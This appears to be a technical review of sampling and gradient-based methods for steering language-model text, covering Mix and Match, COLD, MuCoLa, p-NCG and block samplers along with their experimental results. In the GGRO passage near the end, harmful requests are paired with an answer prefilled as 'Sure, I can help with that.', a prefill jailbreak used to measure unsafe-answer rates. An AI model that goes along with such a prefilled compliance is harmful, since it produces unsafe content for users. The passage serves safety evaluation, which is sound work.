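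Goyal and colleagues tested the sampler on translation from German into English, using a masked model that also reads the German sentence. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Degenerate Gibbs sampling scored 9.0, and Metropolis-Hastings with E_norm scored 24.7. They also tried gradually lowering the temperature to concentrate the chain on the lowest energies, which is closer to searching for the best translation than to sampling. With E_raw, the score on the full test set then rose to 30.1, close to the 30.2 of an autoregressive model.

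Three people used a four-point scale to rate 120 sentences generated without a source text. With BERT-base, average coherence was 1.23 for degenerate Gibbs sampling, 1.60 for E_norm and 2.05 for E_raw. The correction clearly helped, but even the best average was below the middle of the scale.

Restricting the masked model to its most probable tokens makes degenerate Gibbs sampling look much better in translation. When the allowed tokens were limited to those that together held 80% of the probability, the BLEU score rose from 9.0 to 23.6. But the share of steps that produced a new sentence fell from 36% to 6%, so the chain had almost stopped exploring. The Metropolis-Hastings chains moved slowly even without the restriction. They accepted about 90% of proposals, but only 11 to 13% of steps changed the text because the translation model usually proposed the token that was already there.

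### How well BERT's energy models language

A faithful sampler can be no better than its target, and there is evidence against both energies. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) tested them by hiding two words at a time in human-written sentences, a case small enough to compute the normalising constant. It compared them with a simple baseline in which BERT predicts each hidden word as if it were independent of the other. The energy built from probabilities did worse than this baseline in five of eight comparisons, and the one built from logits did worse in all eight.

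The gaps were largest for neighbouring words. On one set of simple sentences, the perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) was 75 for the independent guess, 126 for the energy built from probabilities and 13,568 for the one built from logits. A likely reason for the last figure is that BERT's training fixes only the differences between the logits at a position, not their overall level, so logits from different contexts are not on a common scale.

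One of their examples shows how multiplying predictions can go wrong. In "The man is at the casino", with "man is" hidden, BERT gives "was" a probability of 0.33 after "man" and "is" a probability of 0.02, a ratio of about 16. It also gives "man" a probability of 0.03 before "was" and 0.00002 before "is". The energy multiplies the two predictions for each pair, which makes "man was" about 25,000 times as probable as "man is".

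It is odd, then, that Goyal and colleagues' raters preferred the sentences from E_raw. But the two tests are not directly comparable, since one fills a gap in a human-written sentence, while in the other the chain generates all the text.

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, defend plain resampling. They point out that the chain has a unique long-run distribution if the program picks positions at random and that, by a theorem of Bengio and colleagues, this distribution approaches that of real language as the model's predictions approach the true ones. They ran both plain resampling and Metropolis-Hastings on BERT-base for far longer than Goyal and colleagues had, and recruited about 1,000 English speakers to rate sentences for naturalness from 0 to 100. Among 11-token sentences, those from plain resampling scored 15 points higher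 than those from Metropolis-Hastings and 10 points lower than those from Wikipedia.

This contradicts the earlier ratings, for which the chains generated sentences of 15 to 45 tokens. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the flaws of Metropolis-Hastings may appear only in long chains. They found that the texts with the best energies were often repetitive, and that Wikipedia sentences tended to have worse energies than less natural ones. So the rejection step may have worked correctly but led the chain to a poor target. Plain resampling is still of little use for steering, because it provides no energy to combine with a discriminator.

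Both samplers can also get stuck. Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains of plain resampling on BERT for 10,000 steps each and found 17 traps, in which the text hardly changed for 150 to 4,950 steps. One chain stayed for 650 steps on "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar", where every token is the one BERT rates most probable given the others. The longest trap was a row of 15 full stops, and Goyal and colleagues' energies also give very low values to this kind of text. With the same proposals, a Metropolis-Hastings chain is at least as likely to stay unchanged at each step, since it can also reject. Leaving a trap often requires changing several tokens at once, which a one-token sampler can't do.

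### Mix and Match step by step

Mireshghallah and colleagues made this sampler into a steering method, Mix and Match, by adding terms to the BERT energy. To revise a source text s, they use

E(x) = E_raw(x) + α E_disc(x) + β E_hamm(x, s) + γ E_fuzzy(x, s)

E_raw is the fluency term, and E_disc is the discriminator's −log p(attribute | x). The edit term, E_hamm, counts the tokens that differ between x and s. E_fuzzy measures how much x and s differ in meaning, using BertScore, which compares the representations that a language model (here RoBERTa-large) computes for the words of each text.

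Text that continues a prompt has no source text, so its energy contains only the first two terms. For some tasks, Mireshghallah and colleagues also used word counts as energies, such as the number of words from a list on the desired topic.

The sampler works as follows:

1. Start with the source text. For a new text, start with the prompt followed by mask tokens, one for each token still to write. The prompt never changes.
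2. Choose a position at random and mask it.
3. Draw a token for that position from BERT's probabilities.
4. Compute the energy of the changed text.
5. Keep the change with the acceptance probability given above, using the new energy. Otherwise, put the old token back.
6. Go on until every position that may change has had its turn, which completes one pass. Run 8 passes for most revisions and 15 for new texts, and output the last text. (For changes of formality, they ran only 5.)

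Suppose the discriminator favours praise and the current text is "The film was superb". The program masks the last word. BERT gives "superb" a probability of 0.05 and "long" a probability of 0.20, and the program draws "long". If the change raises the energy by 1, the acceptance probability is

exp(−1) × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.37 × 0.25 = 0.09

Based on the rise in energy alone, the chain would accept a proposal to replace "superb" with "long" 37% of the time. The second factor lowers this rate because BERT proposes "long" four times as often as "superb". The chain always accepts the reverse replacement.

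The experiments use very large weights on some terms. For changing the sentiment of a review, the weight is 100 on the discriminator, 50 or 25 on edits, and 1 on fluency. If the discriminator's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the energy falls by 100 × log(0.6/0.5), or about 18, which makes the text about 80 million times as probable if the other terms stay the same. The target distribution is therefore very far from the language model's own distribution conditioned on the attribute.

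With an edit weight of 50, each additional changed token has to multiply the discriminator's probability by at least 1.65 to pay for itself, unless it also improves fluency. Once that probability exceeds 0.61, no single further change can do so. Mireshghallah and colleagues varied the weights on the review task, with these results:

| Terms in the energy | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Tokens changed | Wanted sentiment |
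|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 3,825 | 8.4 | 84.5% |
| Fluency | 101 | 5.9 | 29.3% |
| Discriminator and fluency | 143 | 7.1 | 96.5% |
| Fluency and edits | 110 | 0.002 | 5.0% |
| All three | 192 | 1.8 | 82.8% |

The last column uses a classifier that is not part of the energy function, which makes it a fairer test than the discriminator that guided the sampler. Without the fluency term, the sampler produces text that scores well on the discriminator but has extremely low probability under GPT-2. Without the edit term, it changes so much that little of the original text remains.

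### Revising sentences

One test changed how much agency a sentence gives its characters, for example by replacing "needed" with "got". Mireshghallah and colleagues compared Mix and Match with PowerTransformer, a rewriting model trained for this task, on 549 sentences from short stories. They judged whether a revision had succeeded using a published lexicon of how much agency each verb implies.

With a discriminator and the edit term, Mix and Match succeeded on 69.0% of sentences, and the basic PowerTransformer on 69.2%. A version of PowerTransformer that makes verbs with the wanted agency more probable reached 85.0%, and Mix and Match reached 89.4% when its energy also counted such verbs. These two versions used the same lexicon that was used to score them, so their results are better evidence that they can increase the number of such verbs than that they improve how a person is portrayed.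 Some revisions also changed the events described. For example, "whitney is going to fail her test" became "whitney is set to get her test".

The second task was to reverse the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews. The baselines were two systems trained to change style. With the higher edit weight, Mix and Match produced the target sentiment in 82.9% of cases and changed 1.8 tokens per sentence. The baselines produced it in 79.8% and 80.2% of cases and changed about 4 tokens per sentence. With the lower edit weight, Mix and Match reached 90.0% and changed 2.8 tokens. People who rewrote the same sentences changed 5.8 tokens on average.

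Mix and Match also had the best BLEU score against these human rewrites, 19.7 compared with 18.7 and 17.0. But leaving text alone raises this score. The setting in the table that changed almost nothing scored 23.6, higher than any of the systems.

The third task was to make informal sentences about music and entertainment formal, and formal ones informal, using 1,051 sentences from the GYAFC dataset. BLEU was 27.7 for Mix and Match at its better setting and 15.8 and 14.2 for the two trained systems, though the same caution applies. The outside classifier rated 19 to 23% of Mix and Match's formal versions as formal, against 3% and 8% for the trained systems. However, it rated only 9% of the formal versions written by people as formal, so it is a poor measure for this task.

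Mix and Match had a worse perplexity under GPT-2 than the other systems, at 194 compared with 123 and 144. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to leftover emoticons and stray symbols, which the other systems removed because they rewrote each sentence from scratch. At its better-scoring setting, Mix and Match changed an average of 2.5 tokens, while the human versions differed from their sources by 7.7.

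These small edits are well suited to changing sentiment, which often depends on one or two adjectives. Formality more often requires a different construction, and the sampler can't add or remove tokens to fit one. Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, add that masking destroys information, because BERT is unlikely to propose a name again once the program has hidden it. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the chosen weights and how much from the sampler. With no edit term, the chain changed about seven tokens in a review, so it could make larger changes, but it did not keep the meaning.

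### Writing from a prompt

To test the generation of new text, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared Mix and Match with PPLM, which steers GPT-2 through its hidden states. Both systems generated favourable and unfavourable continuations of 14 short prompts, such as "the movie", at three lengths. For each of 240 pairs of outputs, three crowd workers chose the more fluent text by majority vote.

| Length in tokens | People preferring Mix and Match | GPT-2 perplexity, Mix and Match / PPLM | Wanted sentiment, Mix and Match / PPLM |
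|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71.1% | 264 / 113 | 65.1% / 58.0% |
| 20 | 62.9% | 167 / 61 | 65.9% / 57.6% |
| 50 | 46.7% | 122 / 29 | 68.6% / 60.7% |

GPT-2 scored PPLM's text as more fluent at every length, including lengths at which people disagreed with its scores. PPLM generates text with GPT-2, and some of its outputs ended in repetition, to which language models tend to assign high probability. BERT's energy had the opposite bias and always favoured Mix and Match.

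The result at 50 tokens is close to a tie, given the number of pairs, but the decline from 71.1% is too large to be due to chance. The decline suggests that one-token edits are better for refining a short sentence than for building a long passage. GPT-2 generates each word from all the preceding text. Mix and Match starts from a row of masks, so it chooses its first words with little context and then has only 15 passes to make distant parts of the text fit together.

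Slow mixing may be only part of the explanation, because BERT's energy may also be a worse guide for longer texts. Yamakoshi and colleagues ran their chains for thousands of passes, and the Metropolis-Hastings sentences still became less natural with length, more steeply than sentences from plain resampling did. The comparison with PPLM can't separate the two causes.

For topic control, Mix and Match and FUDGE each generated 140 texts of 20 tokens, one for each combination of 7 topics and 20 prompts. People preferred the fluency of Mix and Match in 63.5% of comparisons. FUDGE's texts contained more topic words, averaging 1.45 per text, compared with 1.21 for Mix and Match and 0.23 for unsteered GPT-2. This is unsurprising because FUDGE had a discriminator trained for the purpose, while Mix and Match only counted words from a list.

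FUDGE was also much faster. It took 0.4 seconds to produce a 20-token text, compared with 8 seconds for Mix and Match and 16 for PPLM. Mix and Match took 3 seconds to revise an existing text. Most of Mix and Match's computation goes to the fluency term, which masks each position separately. Fifteen passes over 20 positions make 300 proposals, and scoring each one takes 20 BERT evaluations, for a total of 6,000. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the total.

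These results are from 2022 and concern small models: BERT-base (110 million parameters) and competing systems built on GPT-2 or trained from scratch. We can't tell from them how one-token editing would compare with asking a current model to rewrite a sentence. The method has remained in use. *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (2025) combines a weighted sum of scores with Metropolis-Hastings and proposals from a masked model, though it masks several random tokens at once. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) applies Gibbs-style sampling to large language models to extract what they have learned about how variables are related.

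A stronger masked model would probably propose more fluent words, but the discriminator would still affect only whether a proposed word is accepted, not which words are proposed. If the favourable words for a position have a combined probability of 2%, the program has only a 15% chance of proposing any of them there in eight passes.

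## Using gradients to propose edits

With the gradient of the energy, a program can take the discriminator into account when it proposes an edit, as well as when it accepts or rejects one. Neural language models and classifiers first turn each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If every term of the energy comes from such a network, the energy is a differentiable function of those numbers, and its gradient ∇E(x) gives the rate at which the energy changes with each of them. For a nearby text x′,

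E(x′) − E(x) ≈ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x)

x and x′ stand for the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass through the networks gives the whole gradient. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a program can then estimate the effect of about a million one-token edits without running the networks again.

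The estimate is reliable only close to x, and the embeddings of other words may not be close. It also ignores interactions between edits. Suppose a language has only two words, with embeddings −1 and +1, and a text of two tokens has energy −x₁x₂. Matching pairs have energy −1 and mismatched pairs +1. At (+1, +1) the gradient is (−1, −1), so the estimated increase in energy from changing one word is 2, which is correct. The estimated increase from changing both is 4, but the true increase is 0 because the new pair also matches.

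### Langevin dynamics

On continuous spaces, the simplest way to sample with a gradient is Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

x ← x − (α/2) ∇E(x) + √α ξ

The step size α is a small positive number, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The gradient moves x towards lower energy, while the noise keeps it from settling at the lowest point. With small steps, the points x visits eventually follow a density proportional to exp(−E(x)). Larger steps introduce an error. For example, if x is a single number and E(x) = x²/2, the variance should be 1, but the update gives 1.03 for α = 0.1 and 1.33 for α = 1.

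*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) explains that Langevin dynamics is a simplified form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats x as a particle, gives it a random momentum, simulates its motion over a landscape whose height is the energy, and accepts or rejects the end point by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Langevin dynamics simulates only one step and usually accepts every move.

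Either way, the particle moves through a continuous space in which almost no point is a word. Three methods deal with this problem differently.

### COLD, MuCoLa and Structured Voronoi Sampling

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced COLD, which works on continuous values and turns them into words only at the end. At each position it keeps a "soft token", which is a list of logits, one for every word in the vocabulary. The logits are converted to probabilities and used to compute a weighted average of word embeddings, which the language model can take as input in place of a word. COLD runs Langevin dynamics on the logits. When it fills the gap in "The … has eight legs", for example, one energy term measures how well the model predicts "has eight legs" after the soft tokens.

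Picking the token with the highest logit at each position often gives clumsy text, so COLD works from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's k most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest logit.

In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) work on the embeddings instead, which saves memory because an embedding is much shorter than a list of logits for the whole vocabulary. Their method, MuCoLa, takes a Langevin step and then moves each position to the nearest word embedding, so every step ends at a real text. When they left out this projection, most of the low-energy results were garbled. Neural networks can give excellent scores to inputs that don't correspond to any words.

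MuCoLa also adjusts the constraint weights as it runs instead of fixing them in advance. The user sets a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.1, and the program raises the constraint's weight while the text violates the threshold and lowers the weight towards zero once the text complies.

Structured Voronoi Sampling, by Amini and colleagues, spreads each word's probability over a region of space. A word's Voronoi cell contains the points that are closer to its embedding than to any other word's. If the total probability in each cell equals the probability of its word, a program can sample a point and read off the word whose cell contains it. The density is smooth inside each cell but jumps at the boundaries, so Amini and colleagues use a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in which the particle changes speed or bounces back when it meets a boundary. They keep the acceptance test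 and prove detailed balance for the spread-out distribution.

### Why none of the three has the intended long-run distribution

Du and colleagues examine these methods with a toy language model whose only words are −1 and +1. The tokens form a ring, and each matching pair of neighbours lowers the energy. The distribution is small enough to compute exactly. The two-token energy above is a smaller version of this model, where the target probability of a matching pair is e/(e + 1/e), or 0.88.

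COLD's Langevin steps use the same energy formula as the language model, but apply it to points between the words. The probability of a region then depends on the energy throughout that region, and the target distribution places no restriction on the energy between words. To see how much this matters, add the term (c/2)(x₁² + x₂²) to the two-token energy. Both words have a square of 1, so every text gains the same energy c and the target does not change. The samplers' output does change:

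| c | Target probability of a match | Exact sampling of the continuous density, then taking the nearest word | MuCoLa's update with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

If c is below 1, the energy falls without limit as x₁ and x₂ grow together, and the continuous density does not exist. Du and colleagues warn that the chain can then escape to infinity. A real language model has no adjustable c, but it is trained only on actual words, so its behaviour between them is largely accidental. COLD's final filtering step changes the distribution again.

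MuCoLa's chain always returns to words, so it uses the gradient only at those points. Gradients at isolated points don't determine the energies there, even up to a constant, so two energy functions can have the same gradients at every word but different target distributions. MuCoLa would behave the same way with both. The table shows the converse case, where the gradients change but the target doesn't. Du and colleagues found that, on their longer ring of tokens, MuCoLa came fairly close to the target for some step sizes but matched it for none, while COLD was far off. They suggest that being closer to the target may be why MuCoLa produces better text than COLD.

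To give each cell the right total probability, Structured Voronoi Sampling has to divide by the cell's volume, weighted by a Gaussian density, which nobody can compute. The published sampler assumes that all cells have the same volume. This is true by symmetry in the two-word model, so the sampler is correct there. In a real vocabulary, the volumes differ, and a word whose cell has twice the assumed volume gets twice its proper weight.

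Computing the volumes of the cells exactly is #P-hard. Du and colleagues tried approximate algorithms and found that they barely worked beyond 100 dimensions, while GPT-2's embeddings have around 1,000. The same difficulty rules out fixing MuCoLa with a Metropolis-Hastings correction, which requires the probability of proposing each text. For MuCoLa, this is the probability that a noisy step lands in a particular set of cells.

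### A gradient proposal with a correction

Du and colleagues avoid the cells by never leaving the words. A Langevin step makes words far from the point x − (α/2)∇E(x) less likely, and a program can get the same effect by computing a Gaussian score at each word's embedding and rescaling the scores to sum to 1. Multiplying out the square in the Gaussian gives a gradient term and a distance term. The resulting proposal, called p-NCG, is

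q(x′ | x) ∝ exp( −½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / (2α) )

The gradient term favours texts with a lower estimated energy. The distance term penalises texts far from x, where the estimate is unreliable. This second term sums the absolute differences in each coordinate, each raised to the power p. A Gaussian has p = 2, but with GPT-2 a few large coordinates could then dominate the sum and make acceptance rare, so Du and colleagues use other powers.

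Both terms are sums over positions, so the program can draw a new token for every position in parallel. The probability of the whole proposal is then the product of the individual token probabilities, which makes the Metropolis-Hastings correction possible. After drawing x′, the program computes the energy and gradient there, computes the probability of proposing x from x′, and applies the usual acceptance rule. Each proposal takes one forward and one backward pass through the networks, whereas the BERT energy in Mix and Match needs a separate evaluation for every position.

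Because of the factor of ½, when the energy is a quadratic function of the embeddings, the gradient terms for the forward and reverse moves combine to give the exact energy difference between the two texts. The proposal then fails to satisfy detailed balance by itself only because of the rescaling factors, which matter less as the steps shrink. Du and colleagues prove that for such energies the long-run distribution approaches the target as α goes to zero, even without a correction.

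They also prove that for the same energies, the mixing time without the acceptance test grows at least exponentially in 1/α, so replacing the test with small steps makes mixing slow. The two-token example shows both effects. With p = 2 and no added term, the odds of changing a given word in a matching pair are exp(−1 − 2/α).

| Step size α | Long-run probability of a match, uncorrected | Average steps until a matching pair changes |
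|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | about 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | about 660 million |

With the acceptance test, the long-run probability is 0.88 at any step size, so the user can choose α for speed. The theorem doesn't cover real language models, whose energies are not quadratic, but the distance penalty that freezes the toy chain also applies to them.

The second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin (GwL), changes one position n at a time:

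q(xₙ′ | x) ∝ exp( −∇ₙE(x) · (xₙ′ − xₙ) − ‖xₙ′ − xₙ‖ₚᵖ / α )

The proposal approximates an exact Gibbs step, using the gradient to estimate the energies of all possible replacements. Du and colleagues expect the sampler to accept almost no proposals without the distance term. They also exclude the current token as a candidate, since proposing no change wastes a step, and again correct the result with the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

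p-NCG can change every position at once, but in practice it does so only at the beginning, when the text is a random string of tokens. Once a sentence has formed, it changes at most one word per step, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing. The two-token example suggests that this happens because the gradient predicts the effect of a single edit but can greatly overstate how much two edits that belong together would raise the energy. Du and colleagues therefore start with p-NCG and switch to GwL, which changes one token at a time, as the chain approaches convergence. Gradients help find good single edits, but the chain must still move between good sentences one word at a time.

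### Tests with GPT-2

As a first check, Du and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 with no added constraint and compared the energies with those of 2,000 texts generated by ordinary sampling from the model. The energies from p-NCG and GwL soon reached the right level. MuCoLa's fell at first but then stayed at a wrong level, which shows that its chain hadn't converged. Having the right average energy doesn't prove that the other two converged, since a chain stuck among typical-looking sentences could also have it.

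The steering experiment used a frozen GPT-2, fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, and a classifier for the type of food, such as Italian or Japanese. Each method generated 20 reviews of 20 tokens for each of seven types, 140 in all. A different classifier was used to check whether each review matched the requested type.

| Method | Success | Perplexity | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.12 | 5.1 | 0.40 |
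| FUDGE | 0.30 | 5.6 | 0.39 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.1 | 0.26 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.22 |
| p-NCG | 0.96 | 6.8 | 0.23 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 0.99 | 5.2 | 0.20 |

The hybrid sampler matched the requested type almost every time, with a perplexity close to that of unsteered GPT-2. FUDGE, which uses a classifier for unfinished text to guide each next token, produced fluent text that was usually not of the requested type. Structured Voronoi Sampling matched the type nearly as often as the corrected samplers, but its text was considerably less fluent.

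This is good evidence that a correct sampler can also produce good text, but weaker evidence that correctness caused the whole improvement, because the proposals differ in other ways and Du and colleagues tuned the step sizes by hand. The texts were also very short and came from a narrow domain, and the hybrid used only half as many distinct words as unsteered GPT-2. MuCoLa's perplexity varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36, so its average is a poor guide to a typical output.

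### Later methods move from sampling to search

More recent work keeps the gradient but gives up the exact target. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, use it to produce hints for ordinary left-to-right generation. Their method, DAB, keeps a response and a second sequence of "bias tokens", which need not be fluent:

1. Generate a response with the frozen model.
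2. Copy it and use the gradient of the constraint to draw a new token at every position of the copy, in parallel. These are the bias tokens.
3. Generate the response again from left to right. At each position, penalise every candidate token according to the distance between its embedding and that of the bias token.
4. Repeat the last two steps, and return the response that best satisfies the constraint.

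If the bias token is "wonderful", the model can write "great" or "lovely" when either fits better. Because the model rewrites the whole response in each round, it can change many words at once, which p-NCG could not do once a sentence had formed.

Pynadath and Zhang describe DAB as Gibbs sampling from a joint distribution over responses and bias tokens. The constraint in that distribution scores the bias tokens, so the target differs from the model's probabilities multiplied by a score for the response. DAB also only approximates this target. It takes the most probable token at each position instead of sampling one, has no acceptance test, and returns the best response it has seen.

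The method worked well for finding good text. Experiments compared it with COLD, MuCoLa and BOLT, an earlier method that adds continuous adjustments to the model's logits. Each method had to continue prompts with 12, 20 or 50 tokens of favourable text.

| Method | Favourable, by an outside classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.52 | 15.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.84 | 34.8 |
| BOLT | 0.75 | 9.9 |
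| DAB | 0.89 | 11.8 |

DAB generated 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, because it doesn't have to trace the gradient back through the generation of earlier tokens. On the keyword task, COLD and MuCoLa always included the keyword, but with perplexities of 242 and 475. DAB included it 99% of the time with a perplexity of 23. Pynadath and Zhang did not test several constraints at once or compare DAB with p-NCG or GwL.

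Later work applies the same ideas to larger models, replacing the discriminator with a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer). *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies COLD-style Langevin dynamics to the logits of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, SEA, starts from the model's own answer because random starts converge slowly, and stops well before convergence. The paper reports large gains over best-of-N on safety and mathematics.

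Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found instead that SEA's outputs were often incoherent. With Llama 3.1 8B, SEA lowered the average helpfulness score from 8.03 to 7.34, as judged by another language model. Their method, GGRO, intervenes only where the frozen model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. It uses the reward model's gradient to choose a "nudging token" there, lets the model continue until the next uncertain position, and repeats this up to eight times. It keeps the segment with the highest reward.

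One test used harmful requests, with the start of the model's answer already filled in as "Sure, I can help with that." The model gave an unsafe answer 54% of the time when unsteered, 42% with SEA, 34% with best-of-64 and 26% with GGRO. Choosing segments in the same way but without gradients gave 38%, so using the gradient lowered the rate by 12 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 54.0% with the gradient and 52.9% without it, a difference of only about two questions out of 210. GGRO was faster than best-of-64 on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions compared with 1,293.

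Lin and Zhang also tried drawing the nudging token at random in proportion to its gradient score, as a sampler would. This gave worse results on all three benchmarks tested and often introduced incoherent tokens. A large reward model's gradients are noisy, and the method has no acceptance test to reject bad proposals. GGRO therefore always takes the top-scoring token, so it searches for high reward without sampling from a target distribution.

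Proposals like p-NCG's are still used with discrete diffusion models, which generate by gradually refining a noisy sequence of tokens. *Discrete-Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Langevin-Inspired Proposals* (2026) combines a gradient term with a distance penalty and samples all positions in parallel.

### What a gradient requires

All these methods need the weights of every network that supplies a gradient. Unlike Mix and Match, they cannot use a classifier available only through an online service, or a program that runs generated code and reports whether it works. Even a word count needs a smooth substitute. For keywords, COLD and DAB use a differentiable version of the BLEU score.

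The networks also have to split text into the same tokens. If the language model splits "unwatchable" into three tokens and the classifier splits it into two, a gradient for the classifier's second token doesn't correspond to any single edit in the language model's text. MuCoLa also requires all the networks to share one table of embeddings. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers with GPT-2's embeddings, which gives up part of the advantage of using existing classifiers. In GGRO's main experiments, both the language model and the reward model came from the Llama family.

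Most of the samplers also fix the text's length in advance. COLD takes it as an input, MuCoLa starts from a chosen number of random tokens, and p-NCG and GwL replace tokens without adding or removing any. A gradient describes how the energy changes as existing embeddings move, so it doesn't directly estimate the effect of adding a word. GGRO doesn't need a fixed length because the frozen model generates each segment from left to right and determines where it ends.

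## Proposing whole rewrites with a prompted model

A chain that replaces one token at a time mixes slowly when two words have to change together. To turn "How are you?" into "How art thou?", an example from Forristal and colleagues, it has to pass through the ungrammatical "How art you?" or "How are thou?". If the energy of "How art you?" is 6 units above that of the original, the chain accepts a symmetric proposal to move there with probability exp(−6), or about once in 400 tries. It may then change "art" back to "are" instead of changing "you" to "thou", since both lower the energy. A proposal that changes both words at once avoids the ungrammatical sentence. If the discriminator favours Shakespearean English enough to give "How art thou?" lower energy than the original, the chain always accepts a symmetric proposal to move there.

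The proposals in Mix and Match come from BERT, which was trained on modern English and has no information about the task, so it seldom proposes archaic words. Suppose it gives "are" a probability of 0.9 in this position and "art" a probability of one in 10,000. The Metropolis-Hastings rule compensates for the rarity of "art" by accepting it every time, because exp(−6) × 0.9 / 0.0001 is about 22. But it still takes around 10,000 tries for BERT to propose it. BERT's input also doesn't include the word it is replacing.

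### Rewriting the sentence with Flan-T5

Forristal and colleagues keep the energy and the acceptance rule but let a large language model propose a new version of the entire sentence. They use Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google trained to follow instructions. Statisticians call a move that changes several variables together a block update, so this is a block sampler. It works as follows:

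1. Start with the source sentence.
2. Put the current sentence x into a prompt that contains one worked example and an instruction, such as "Rewrite this sentence in the style of William Shakespeare."
3. Draw a rewrite x′ from Flan-T5.
4. Compute the energy of x′. This is a weighted sum of the discriminator's −log p(style | x′) and a measure of how far the meaning of x′ is from that of the source.
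5. Compute q(x′ | x), the probability of this rewrite, and q(x | x′), the probability that Flan-T5 would return the old sentence if the prompt contained the new one.
6. Move to x′ or keep x by the usual Metropolis-Hastings rule, with q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x) as the ratio of proposal probabilities.
7. Repeat from step 2, for 20 steps in the Shakespeare experiments and 10 in those on formality.

Flan-T5 generates text from left to right, so the program can compute the probability of rewriting the old sentence into the new one and the probability of the reverse. The reverse probability takes a single pass because the model only has to score the old sentence, not generate it.

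Flan-T5 receives the whole sentence as input, so it can copy a name and reword everything around it. It also determines where the rewrite ends, so the length can change. The energy has no fluency term because nearly all the rewrites are fluent. Forristal and colleagues found that the format and wording of the prompt mattered, while the choice of worked example made little difference and adding more examples did not help much.

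### A test against exact samples

Forristal and colleagues tested the sampler separately from any style task, using a target distribution that they could also sample exactly. They prompted LLaMA-7B, an autoregressive model, to paraphrase a 13-token sentence, and used the negative log-probability of the paraphrase as the energy. Ordinary generation from LLaMA-7B then gives exact samples from the target, and they drew 1,000 of these.

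They compared the exact samples with the results of 100 chains of each sampler. The block sampler ran for 10 steps per chain and Mix and Match for 130, enough to visit each of the 13 tokens ten times on average. The average energy of the block sampler's texts was closer to that of the exact samples, although it evaluated the target 10 times per sample instead of 130.

As in the GPT-2 test of p-NCG and GwL, matching the target's average energy does not prove that a sampler has the right distribution. Suppose the target consisted of 1,000 equally probable paraphrases, each with an energy of log 1,000, or about 6.9. A sampler that always returned the same paraphrase would match the energies exactly but never produce the other 999 paraphrases.

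The comparison also lacks a control in which Flan-T5 rewrites the sentence without an acceptance test. One language model may already assign high probability to another's paraphrases, so it is hard to tell how much the Markov chain contributed. Mix and Match was also at a disadvantage because it cannot produce a paraphrase of a different length. The counts of 10 and 130 include only evaluations of the target. Flan-T5-XXL has about 100 times as many parameters as BERT-base and writes each proposal token by token, so the block sampler may not have used less computation overall.

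### Style transfer and reranking

The main experiments used 100 sentences from a dataset that pairs Shakespeare's lines with modern versions and 300 from the GYAFC formality dataset. Besides Mix and Match, Forristal and colleagues tested a form of best-of-N they call sample-and-rerank, which draws N independent rewrites of the source from Flan-T5 and keeps the one with the lowest energy.

Each output's score is its similarity in meaning to a human rewrite, or zero if the discriminator classifies it as the wrong style or a second classifier labels it not fluent. The overall score is the average over all sentences. The table gives the overall score, followed in parentheses by the share of outputs in the wanted style.

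| Direction | Block sampler | Mix and Match | Sample-and-rerank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.286 (90%) | 0.051 (24%) | 0.245 (78%) |
| Shakespearean to modern | 0.320 (97%) | 0.151 (47%) | 0.329 (77%) |
| Informal to formal | 0.504 (91%) | 0.032 (8%) | 0.408 (88%) |
| Formal to informal | 0.382 (91%) | 0.266 (95%) | 0.385 (84%) |

The block sampler scored higher in all four directions than both Mix and Match and STRAP, a system trained to paraphrase text into a given style. When asked to modernise "Thou wouldst else have made thy tale large", Mix and Match only replaced the last word with "simpler", which left the sentence archaic and changed its meaning. The block sampler wrote a new sentence in modern English, but began it with "If you'd been sensible", an idea not in the original.

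The comparison with reranking is closer. The block sampler has a statistically significant lead when rewriting into Shakespearean and into formal English. Reranking leads in the other two directions, but by only 0.009 and 0.003, and with so few sentences these results are effectively ties. When modernising text, the block sampler reached the wanted style more often than reranking, but its outputs were less similar to the human versions (0.344 against 0.431).

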